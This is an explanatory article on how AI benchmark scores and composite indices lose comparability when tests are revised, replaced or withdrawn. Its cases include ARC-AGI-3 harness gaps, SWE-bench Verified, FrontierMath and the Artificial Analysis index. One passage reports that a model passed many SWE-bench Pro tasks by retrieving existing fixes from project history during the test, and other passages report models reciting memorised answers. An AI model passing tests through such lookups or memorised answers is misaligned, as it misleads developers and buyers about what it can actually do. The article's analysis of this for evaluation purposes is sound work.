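# What happens when shared AI benchmarks or compute-reporting rules are changed or withdrawn

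## What shared AI measures do and how a change breaks them

A reference measure is a number that many parties use to compare things, such as the consumer price index or a school examination grade. In artificial intelligence (AI), the main reference measures are scores on standard tests, indices that combine many tests into one number, and estimates of the computation used to train a model. AI companies quote these figures when they launch a product, customers use them to choose between models, and forecasters fit trends to them. Some laws and company safety policies take effect when one of these figures reaches a particular value.

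All of these uses depend on the number keeping its meaning, but that meaning often changes. The people who run a test correct its questions, release a harder version or stop maintaining it, usually for good reasons. This can create a break in the series, a point after which new figures may look like the old ones but no longer measure the same thing in the same way.

### Basic terms

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. An early example for language models is GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A model's score is its result under the marking rule. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a GSM8K score of 92% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a model from the US company OpenAI.

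Language models take in text and images and put out text, so someone has to write code that turns a task into requests to the model and its replies into answers or moves. That code, together with its tools, prompts and limits, is the harness. One harness for a mathematics test might let the model run its own programs while it works, and another might accept only a single written answer.

A test is saturated when leading models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *Results* table, for example, ten models released between June and November 2026 all score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the foundation's ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. On ARC-AGI-2, the same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years.

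Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on a web page of exam answers may recite them without being able to work them out. For this reason, the ARC Prize Foundation takes its top scores only from task sets it does not publish, according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Keeping questions private does not fully solve the problem, because a developer can still train a model on tasks that closely resemble the test.

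A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, counted under a stated rule about what to include. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or word fragment) of training text. By that rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

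### The parts that make up a score

A benchmark score depends on the model and its settings, the task set, the harness and the grading rule. The guide *Understanding AI Benchmarks* lists all of these as inputs except the task set, which also belongs on the list. A change in any of them can move the score even if the rest stay the same, so "GPT-6.2's score" is not a property of the model alone.

A model's benchmark score depends on the grading rule. Some benchmarks credit a model if it solves a task at least once in five attempts, while others require it to succeed all five times. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it would score about 99.8% (1 − 0.3⁵) under the lenient rule and 17% (0.7⁵) under the strict one.

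A model's score also depends on the task set, even within one benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the published games of ARC-AGI-3 and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Contamination could explain such a gap, but so could a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

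ARC-AGI-3 is also the most striking recent example of how much a harness can affect scores. Its tasks are small computer games without instructions. At every step the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and it must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Grading compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the number people needed when they first played the game. A score of 100% means that the model completed every level in no more actions than this human baseline.

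In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on this test in one harness and 70.3% in another. The ARC Prize Foundation runs both harnesses, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an account of the previous Astra model, explains how they differ. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer built. With OpenAI's models, it preserves the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

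The table shows the two results for four models. The figures come from ARC Prize and from the news report by Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model (developer) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

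The adapter figure for Fable 5.2 is an inference. ARC Prize's results table gives 97.72% without naming the harness, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows only the Standard and adapter harnesses, and the Standard result is the lower of the two.

No fixed correction would convert one column into the other, because the gap is about 17 points for Fable 5.2 and about 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. The effect of the reasoning setting also depends on the harness. When ARC Prize varied how much GPT-6 Astra could reason, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter.

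Which column is right depends on what the reader wants to know. The Standard harness better shows how models compare on equal terms, while the adapter is closer to what customers get when they use the developer's own software. OpenAI had already raised this issue over GPT-5.6 Sol, which it ran with retained reasoning and condensed context to get a better result than the official 7.8%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize now reports both results.

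Outside teams can widen the range of scores further. Zeng and colleagues built a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 95.35% on the published games with no change to the model. The team also took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Because the settings and the grading rule changed along with the harness, not all of the gain over 13.33% came from the harness.

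### Who relies on the numbers

Developers use scores to support launch claims. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement opens with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working software attacks. Launch announcements often compare models tested under different conditions. In November OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that the two models ran at different reasoning settings, and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. Leaving out nine tasks can move an average by a few points, a good part of the lead.

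Buyers seldom have time to test every model, so many look at an index. *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, from the business news site PYMNTS, reports that Fable 5.2 ranks first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with a score of 65. It calls the index the independent scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Fable leads only at its maximum reasoning effort, and that one step down it ties with its rivals at 62.

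Forecasters need a data series long enough to extrapolate from. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this is difficult because tests saturate, and scores on the harder tests that replace them are not comparable with the old ones. The evaluation nonprofit METR and Epoch AI have made well-known attempts to get round this problem. METR rates tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, and Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). People also bet on benchmark results on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

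Regulators and company safety teams can use a number as a trigger. Some laws apply only when training compute exceeds a set threshold. OpenAI's safety policy defines High and Critical levels for dangerous capabilities, and the company relies partly on tests to decide whether a model has reached them. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to outside users at the High level for AI self-improvement. These tests do not always have a fixed cut-off. Reviewing Anthropic's equivalent assessment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz complains that nobody outside the company can tell what higher result on the biology tests would have reached the threshold.

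Government tests saturate too. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, had failed every time. The pass rate distinguishes those two models, but it can't show that a later model is better than Astra, which already scored 100%.

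### Four kinds of change

When maintainers revise a benchmark, they fix faulty questions, add tasks or adjust the marking but keep the name, so a competitor's score from some months ago may come from what is in effect a different test. They usually signal a revision with a version number. Of the nine benchmarks that Mowshowitz lists from the graphs in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 launch, eight have one, including the Artificial Analysis index (version 5.0.1). People quoting a result can easily leave the number out, as the PYMNTS report did.

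A replacement gets a new name. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 each replaced an easier predecessor as the test to watch, and ARC-AGI-4 should follow in early 2027. The break is easy to see because ARC Prize lists each generation in its own column. Some cases fall between replacement and revision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GDPval v2, an internal test built on long projects from fields such as consulting and finance, as the next iteration of its earlier GDPval. For a reader who records both under "GDPval", the change is effectively a revision, whatever OpenAI intended.

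When maintainers withdraw a measure, they stop supporting it without replacing it. Old scores stay on record, but nobody corrects errors or adds new models under the same conditions. The closest example among AI benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software bugs and feature requests.

In the last kind of change, the measure stays the same, but developers stop reporting it or report it differently without announcing it. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* observed that OpenAI did not mention the ARC tests when it presented GPT-5 in August 2025, although they had featured in earlier launches. GPT-5 had scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, against about 16% for Grok 4 from the rival company xAI. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether that was the reason for the omission. The two models could still be compared only because ARC Prize ran them itself.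 An internal test has no such backup, so when OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026), the public series was left with a gap.

### Four consequences

Changing a benchmark most directly breaks the trend in its scores. GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, so a chart labelled only "ARC-AGI" that switched from one generation to the next would falsely show a collapse. It is just as easy to overstate progress. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September in the same column, but the earlier score comes from the official harness without retained reasoning and the later one from the Provider Adapter. GPT-6 Astra's best Standard result is 62.7%, which is still a very large advance on 7.78% but more than 37 points below 100%.

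Rankings also change. On ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the Standard harness but loses by two points with the adapter. A reader who sees only the new list may conclude that one company has overtaken another, even though neither model has changed.

A claim or rule that refers to the number can also change in meaning while its wording stays the same. A contract might require a model to score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra would meet that condition in one harness and fail it in the other. Public claims have the same weakness. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and the 99.9% became the most disputed figure in the debate that followed. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*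 argues that anyone who quotes the figure should include its caveat. Similarly, if the rule for counting FLOP changes, a model can cross a compute threshold with no change in how its developer trained it.

Finally, once a common measure loses its value, each party picks a substitute that suits its own purpose, and the substitutes may not agree. The three benchmarks at the top of OpenAI's September announcement, all with scores of 98% or more, are absent from the nine that Mowshowitz lists for November. Mowshowitz adds that the selection favours OpenAI, as such selections usually do. The independent indices also disagreed. At maximum effort, Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, but the two were level on the ECI. A buyer following one index and a forecaster following the other would have disagreed that month about which company was ahead.

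## Deciding whether to repair, replace or withdraw a benchmark

When the best scores on a benchmark stop rising, the models may have solved nearly everything in it, the grading may reject correct answers, or AI progress may have slowed. Contamination, where models have already seen the answers, can instead push scores up. Maintainers need to know which of these is happening before they act. They can usually repair faulty grading. A saturated test needs a harder replacement, even if its grading is perfect. Contamination is the hardest to fix because nobody can reliably make a model forget those answers, so withdrawal is often the only option.

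### Finding out what is wrong

One sign of saturation is that strong models' scores cluster and their confidence intervals overlap, as the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) notes in its summary of a talk on the coding test SWE-bench Pro. These intervals are wider on tests with fewer tasks. At a score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.8 points on a test with 500 tasks and about 6 points on one with 41, so a three-point lead on either is weak evidence that one model is better unless someone compares the models task by task. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that Artificial Analysis has removed from its index, is a clear example of saturation. Six models score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it in the table that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra.

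A cluster of scores well below 100% is harder to interpret. If all the leading models fail the same tasks, those tasks may be very hard or the grading may be wrong, and someone has to read them to find out. Results for individual tasks show where to start. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page, for example, lists these results for 68 test subjects on the 113 tasks of a newer coding benchmark. The lab fits the results to a Rasch model, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between an AI model's ability and a task's difficulty. A task that weak models pass and strong models fail does not fit that pattern, so an auditor should look at it early.

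An auditor who reads only the tasks that models failed can find grading that is too strict, but will miss overly lenient grading, which can show up in the tasks that models passed. The auditor will therefore find only reasons to think that models are better than their scores.

To test for contamination, an evaluator can ask a model to recite a question or its answer from a small hint. If the model can do this, it has seen the material, but that does not prove that its score rose as a result. Comparing its scores on exposed and secret questions measures the effect more directly. Epoch AI's FrontierMath allows this comparison because OpenAI, which funded it, can see only part of it. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved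 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few problems the comparison could easily miss a modest effect.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct solutions, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

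Each task gives a model a bug report or feature request from a public Python project, along with the project's code from before the fix. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests that will grade it. It gets credit only if its code passes all of them, both those the original code failed and those it already passed. OpenAI built the Verified set in 2024, after finding that many tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. The benchmark became standard in launch announcements, and OpenAI also used it in its safety assessments.

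By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the total, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In about 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. In another 26 or so, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. The rest had other problems.

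A correct solution can fail when the tests require something the task description leaves out. In one task from the Python tool pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a solution that uses a different name fails. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover all three issues that the original fix dealt with, but the description mentions only one.

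The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best result. That limit alone could explain the slowdown.

However, a model can sometimes pass a flawed task. For example, it can pass the pylint task if it happens to choose the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If all 31 were among the 82, the highest possible score would be at least 89.8%. The 83.6% figure is better treated as roughly the most a model should score without lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answers. A score far above it would be a reason to suspect contamination.

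At least 16.4% of the benchmark was faulty. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, which would imply about 297 faulty tasks, because OpenAI picked the 138 audited tasks on the grounds that a strong model often failed them. Faulty tests cause failures, so this kind of fault should be far more common in those tasks than in the rest. The other 362 tasks may have different faults, such as tests that let incomplete fixes through, which an audit of failures would not find.

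To test for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, its tests and the original human fix, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A second model rated how much specific information the tested models revealed, and another check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description, and Gemini did so when given little more than a task's identification number.

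This is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI gave examples instead of a count, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown. The most direct evidence of an effect comes from a task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description does not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled this parameter from a later release of the software.

OpenAI was right to withdraw the benchmark rather than remove the 82 faulty tasks and keep the other 418. The repaired test would have been close to saturation, and models had partly memorised it. The best model's score of 80.9% meant that it had passed about 404 of the original 500 tasks. If all of those passes were on sound tasks, it would have scored about 97% on the repaired test. Even if 31 were on faulty tasks, it would have scored 89%. The remaining tasks would also have stayed public, and so open to contamination.

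### What happened to the successor

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, as a temporary substitute. It has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would also switch its public dashboard from Verified to Pro. There seems to be no public list of the developers that kept reporting Verified scores, so anyone comparing the score tables published with 2026 model launches has to check which test each one uses.

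Pro did not last long either. In May 2026 Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark DeepSWE, reported that its audit of Pro's automatic grading had found 8% false positives, where a wrong solution passed, and 25% false negatives, where a correct one failed. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* puts the total at roughly a third of the trials Datacurve reviewed, so these percentages appear to be shares of all the trials reviewed. If so, the grading understated the true success rate in those trials by about 17 percentage points.

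OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after concluding from an audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Verdent's *What is SWE-Bench Pro* dates the audit to 8 July 2026, by which time the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, which led to a count of 249 broken tasks.

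The filter covered the whole test, so this percentage can be used as an estimate for the benchmark, unlike the 59.4% for Verified. It is still uncertain, because any faults the filter missed would raise it. The engineers also saw only flagged tasks, so it is unknown how often they would have called an ordinary task broken.

These figures are further evidence that models can pass broken tasks. The top model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers most often blamed tests that check too little in about 69 tasks, and an incomplete fix can pass those. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with other faults, where the model must have guessed well, been lucky or seen the answer before.

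A model can also look up the answer during the test. Hyrax's *63% of Top SWE-Bench Wins Were Lookups, Not Solves* (2026), a vendor's blog post, describes an audit by Naman Jain of the coding-tool company Cursor. In 63% of its successes on Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved an existing fix from the project's public history. When Cursor deleted that history and cut off internet access, the score fell by 14 points. It would have fallen much further if the model had needed all those fixes, so the model could probably have solved most of those tasks unaided. Unlike contamination of the training data, this fault is in the harness, so a maintainer can repair it without changing any tasks.

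DeepSWE avoids several of these problems. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve wrote the test's 113 tasks from scratch, never submitted the solutions to the public projects, and checks what the finished code does, not how the model wrote it. OpenAI now includes DeepSWE in its launch tables, but in September it listed four models from three companies between 72.7% and 74.1%, a range much smaller than the standard error of about four points. The test therefore hardly separates the leaders, although Stanford's researchers list it as not saturated and the top score of 74% supports them. Someone should check the tasks that all the leading models fail before concluding that the models have reached their limit.

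### Does a developer gain by discrediting a test?

A developer gains by discrediting a test on which its rivals do well. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google, and it had earlier left the ARC tests out of its GPT-5 launch when a rival's model led on one of them. So readers had reason to be careful with its account of Verified.

Several facts count against a purely self-serving explanation. OpenAI created Verified, so the audit exposed faults in its own work, and it first noticed contamination in its own models. The tasks it described are public, so anyone can look up the pylint tests and see the missing function name. Five months later OpenAI also retracted its recommendation of Pro, after Datacurve independently found serious grading errors in it.

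None of this is conclusive. Datacurve had a product to promote, and according to VentureBeat's headline, DeepSWE ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 first. GPT-6 Astra also leads the DeepSWE row in OpenAI's September table, by 0.3 points. But OpenAI included results in that table that do not favour it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

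An auditor suspected of trying to change a benchmark's ranking can respond better with data than by defending its motives. If OpenAI published its verdict on each of the 138 tasks, other companies could exclude the faulty tasks and recompute their scores. If the models stayed in the same order, it would be hard to argue that the audit was a way to change the ranking.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark that Epoch AI repaired

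In July 2025 the best model on FrontierMath's Tier 4, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), or 3 of 48 private problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of 41. Epoch AI changed both the problems and the test conditions between these two results.

The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records early changes to the benchmark. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it, but it reran only a selection of recent, strong models. In January 2026, it corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had a grading error, so Epoch AI could regrade old answers. The other had an error in the question, and Epoch AI ran the corrected version only on models that had scored above 10%, which would have excluded o4-mini.

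A much larger revision followed. Epoch AI had once conservatively estimated the error rate at 10%, and in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* it reported knowing of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of problems. After human checks, Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it corrected 135 problems across all tiers and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43 problems, two of them public.

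If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were in the private set and no model could get credit for them, the highest possible score on the old version was about 60%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on version 2 but all scored higher.

So the 6.3% and the 97.6% should not be joined by a line on a chart or used to calculate a rate of progress. But the corrections could explain only part of the rise. Suppose, very generously, that o4-mini had solved all 12 of the problems that Epoch AI corrected as well as the three it originally solved. It would have scored 15 out of 41, or 37%, which is 61 points below GPT-6 Astra. This calculation leaves out the effect of the larger token budget on o4-mini, which nobody has published. Still, the two figures support the statement that models went from solving very few of these problems to solving almost all of them.

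Contamination is also unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6%. Epoch AI held back 20 problems from OpenAI in the old version and removed seven private problems in the new one. Unless Epoch AI has since changed OpenAI's access, at least 13 of the held-back problems remain, and GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in the entire set.

Some users had prepared for a revision. Manifold's forecasting question *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* has a rule that it will use an updated version of the benchmark if the difficulty is comparable. This lets the question continue after a revision, but the rule includes no method for judging comparability when corrections alone raise every score. At one point forecasters put the chance of a score of 90% or more at 4%.

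The repair was useful for about three months. Claude Fable 5 already scored 88% on version 2 at its release, and by September the test was saturated. Epoch AI's newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. A model must supply a proof or disproof that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem.

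Epoch AI planned for contamination of its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark from the start. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that evaluators can leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* records that in October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the 68 problems at once. Leaving out solved problems keeps comparisons fair, but it makes the test smaller and its scores less precise.

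### A formal procedure for retiring benchmarks

In July 2025 San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, proposed a general procedure for these decisions. By deprecation they mean that people should stop using a benchmark, or part of it, to evaluate current and future models. They list seven grounds:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, such as a set where always giving the most common answer scores well
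- a high rate of errors in questions or answers
- an obsolete task
- assumptions that no longer hold
- drift in the meaning of a task or its labels

The list is a good guide to what to look for, but is less helpful for choosing a remedy. San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds, and the cases above suggest that an error threshold would not have worked. OpenAI abandoned a test with known faults in 16.4% of tasks, while Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, which had faults in 42%. The important differences were that FrontierMath's problems were mostly private and its corrected version still left some room for scores to rise. A maintainer should therefore estimate what scores would look like after a repair, and find out how much of the test models have already seen, before deciding whether the repair is worth doing.

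San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that removing the leaked items may be enough to repair a contaminated benchmark. That works if a few questions have leaked from a private set. In Verified, every task came from public code, and different models may have memorised different tasks, so there was no uncontaminated subset to keep.

After an assessment, the maintainer should publish a report and then notify users. The report should give the reasons for the decision, the affected version, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on how to read old results. Epoch AI did most of this for FrontierMath. It gave a month's notice, kept a change log and left the old version online. OpenAI gave detailed reasons for dropping SWE-bench Verified and named an alternative, but it published no corrected scores for earlier models.

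Choosing an alternative takes more care than the procedure requires. San Joaquin and colleagues wrote a fictional report as an example of their method, which retires the original SWE-bench from November 2025 and sends its users to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned Verified three months after that date, and five months later it retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. It had checked Pro for contamination before recommending it, but audited the tasks only afterwards. Anyone who recommends a successor should first audit a sample of its tasks, including some that models pass.

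San Joaquin and colleagues also want a version number beside the benchmark's name wherever it appears, and a permanent digital identifier for each version. If a report gives no version, readers should assume that a model tested before a change took the older one. This is sensible, but developers can copy an old score into a new table, so the publication date does not reliably show which version was used. The version number also has to change when the harness does. When Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token budget, it changed the version to 1.1.0 although the problems stayed the same. Even with version numbers, a developer can make private changes to a benchmark. OpenAI notes under its September table that the Claude scores on BenchCAD, a design test, reflect three such modifications.

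Finally, the procedure lets outsiders such as government agencies deprecate a benchmark if its developers have disappeared or refuse to act. The developers can then appeal. At a minimum, they should get a contact person, a deadline for the decision, a review by independent experts and the chance to propose a partial repair. An appeal would have made little difference to Verified, because OpenAI only decided what to report and couldn't stop anyone else from using the test. It would matter much more under the scheme San Joaquin and colleagues outline for the European Union, where the AI Office would keep a list of deprecated benchmarks and companies would have to update their documents after each notice. Appeals would have to be fast, since FrontierMath's second version was saturated within three months of its release. If an appeal took longer than that, the agency could end up ruling on a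 test that no longer distinguished the leading models.

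## Revising an index and reading the new ranking

When maintainers retire a benchmark, anyone who uses it in a composite index has to revise the index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models independently of their developers, released four major revisions of its Intelligence Index between June and October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 under version 4.1, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 65 under version 5. Someone who did not know the index had changed could easily conclude that the newer model is slightly worse.

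### How weights can reverse a ranking

The maintainer computes a weighted index by multiplying each test score by the test's weight and adding up the results. The table shows two invented models. The old weights are 50% for knowledge, 30% for coding and 20% for office work, and the new ones are 20%, 30% and 50%, in the same order.

| | Knowledge | Coding | Office work | Index, old weights | Index, new weights |
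|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 40 | 74 | 59 |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 64 |

Model A's old index score, for example, is 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 74. A leads by four points under the old weights and trails by five under the new ones, although neither model's answers have changed. A scores 10 points higher on knowledge and on coding, and B scores 20 points higher on office work, so B leads whenever office work makes up more than a third of the index. Both sets of weights are valid, but they suit people who want a model for different jobs.

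The way a maintainer converts scores to a common scale also affects how much each test counts. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, as used in chess, rather than a percentage. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. The test has a 15% weight, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double that without changing the published weight. The company says it may update these constants as models improve.

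### Four revisions in five months

The table gives each test's weight in per cent. An asterisk marks tests whose questions or answers are at least partly private.

| Test | What it covers | v4.1 | v4.2 | v4.3 | v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | office tasks from 44 occupations | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| AA-Briefcase* | long office projects | – | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking | bank customer support | 14 | 5 | – | – |
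| AutomationBench-AA* | workflows across business apps | – | – | 5 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench | technical work on a command line | 16 | 10 | 10 (new edition) | 10 |
| FrontierCode 2.0* | changes to real software projects | – | – | – | 15 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 8 | 10 | 10 | – |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | research work on a command line | – | – | – | 15 |
| CritPt* | research-level physics | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 (new edition) |
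| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 6 | – | – | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 (new edition) |
| AA-Omniscience* | factual recall without false answers | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 (new edition) |
| AA-LCR | reasoning over long documents | 6 | 5 | 5 | – |
| GDP.pdf | questions about long professional PDFs | – | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Total for private tests | | 18 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

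On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1 of its index to give more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps. It dropped IFBench, a saturated test of following instructions, and moved to harder editions of Terminal-Bench and the customer-support test.

Version 4.2 followed on 4 September. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, which was saturated, added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and halved the weight of GDPval-AA. Later that month, version 4.3 kept the weights but replaced two tests. Artificial Analysis explained in a post on X that Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a different harness, replaced 2.1, and AutomationBench-AA replaced τ³-Banking.

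Version 5, released on 28 October, changed the index the most. None of its nine tests was in version 4.1 in the same form. Two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, together received 30% of the weight. For physics, Artificial Analysis now uses 40 of the 70 problems in CritPt's second edition, leaving out 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts.

The company says it is using more private material to prevent gaming. Developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen, or check its practice answers against a secret key. But outsiders also can't inspect the grading, which they could do with SWE-bench Verified. Users of FrontierCode have to trust Artificial Analysis and Cognition, which built the test and sells its own coding agent.

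Smaller updates can also change scores enough to matter. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1, which replaced the models that grade three of the tests and updated τ³-Banking. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between the top two models in the later version 4.2.

### What happened to the scores

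The top score on the index falls when harder tests are added and rises again as better models come out. The Decoder reported that it dropped from 73 to 50 with version 4.0 in January. The blogger datamager noticed that it was 69 in August 2025 but only 61 about a year later, although models had kept improving.

Scores for models already on the list fell by different amounts. The table compares July scores from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) with those in the version 4.3 announcement.

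| Model | v4.1 | v4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 51 | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 44 | −13 |

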